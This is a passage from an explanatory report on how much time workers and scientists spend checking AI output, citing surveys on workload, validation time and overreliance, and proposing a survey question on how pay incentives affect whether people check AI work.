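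A poll for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, comes closer to the question of whether employers allow time for checking. It covered 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Of those who used AI, 46% said their employers expected them to handle more work after they started using it. Extra work can use up the time that AI saves. A claims handler with two hours a day for checking can spend ten minutes on each of 12 files, but only seven and a half on each of 16.

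### Scientists and the time AI saves

Scientists report spending a good deal of time checking AI output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Google sells AI systems, including to scientists. Among the scientists who reported a net time saving from AI, the average was nearly seven hours a week (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026).

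Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Hall adds that the survey's participants came from online panels, so they may include too many frequent AI users.

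About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, over the previous two years. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI seems to have made it easier to produce ideas than to test them.

Checking also differs by field. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that a mathematician might review a proof, while a biologist may have to run a laboratory experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on checking. Much of that work is ordinary scientific testing, which a loan officer's job doesn't include.

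The hours don't show how much output goes unchecked either. A scientist could spend two hours checking one important result and use the rest without reading it. She may have reason to do this. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that "publish or perish" incentives reward speed and volume and make AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour.

What scientists say can be partly compared with usage logs. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. They did this more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. But the logs don't capture checks outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper or running an experiment, so scientists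 may have checked many of the other answers.

### What surveys miss about pay

People can't report overreliance they haven't noticed. Many participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study trusted the AI's wrong answers about films, and might honestly have said in a survey that they saw no need to check. Lee and colleagues also found that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically.

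Workers may also prefer explanations that reflect well on them. They may say they had no time, which puts the blame on the employer, when in fact they couldn't be bothered to check. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may under-report careless use of AI even in an anonymous survey like theirs.

Researchers also seldom ask how employers calculate pay. Lee and colleagues asked about job title, occupation, age, gender and country, but not pay. Gillespie and colleagues compared people by income and found the most complacent or inappropriate AI use among high earners. But a salesperson on commission and an engineer on a fixed salary may earn the same but have very different reasons to hurry.

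It would also help to ask workers, right after they describe a particular piece of AI output and say whether they checked it, "If you had spent ten more minutes checking this, would your pay or performance rating have gone up, gone down or stayed the same?" This question would cover piece rates, quotas and informal pressure from managers, including schemes that workers couldn't name. It would also measure what workers believe they stand to lose, which is what affects their decision.

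Researchers could then compare people in the same occupation who gave different answers. If 50% of those who expected no loss had skipped the check, compared with 60% of those who expected a loss, researchers would need to survey about 390 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Each group would be larger than Lee and colleagues' whole sample, but a small fraction of Gillespie and colleagues'.
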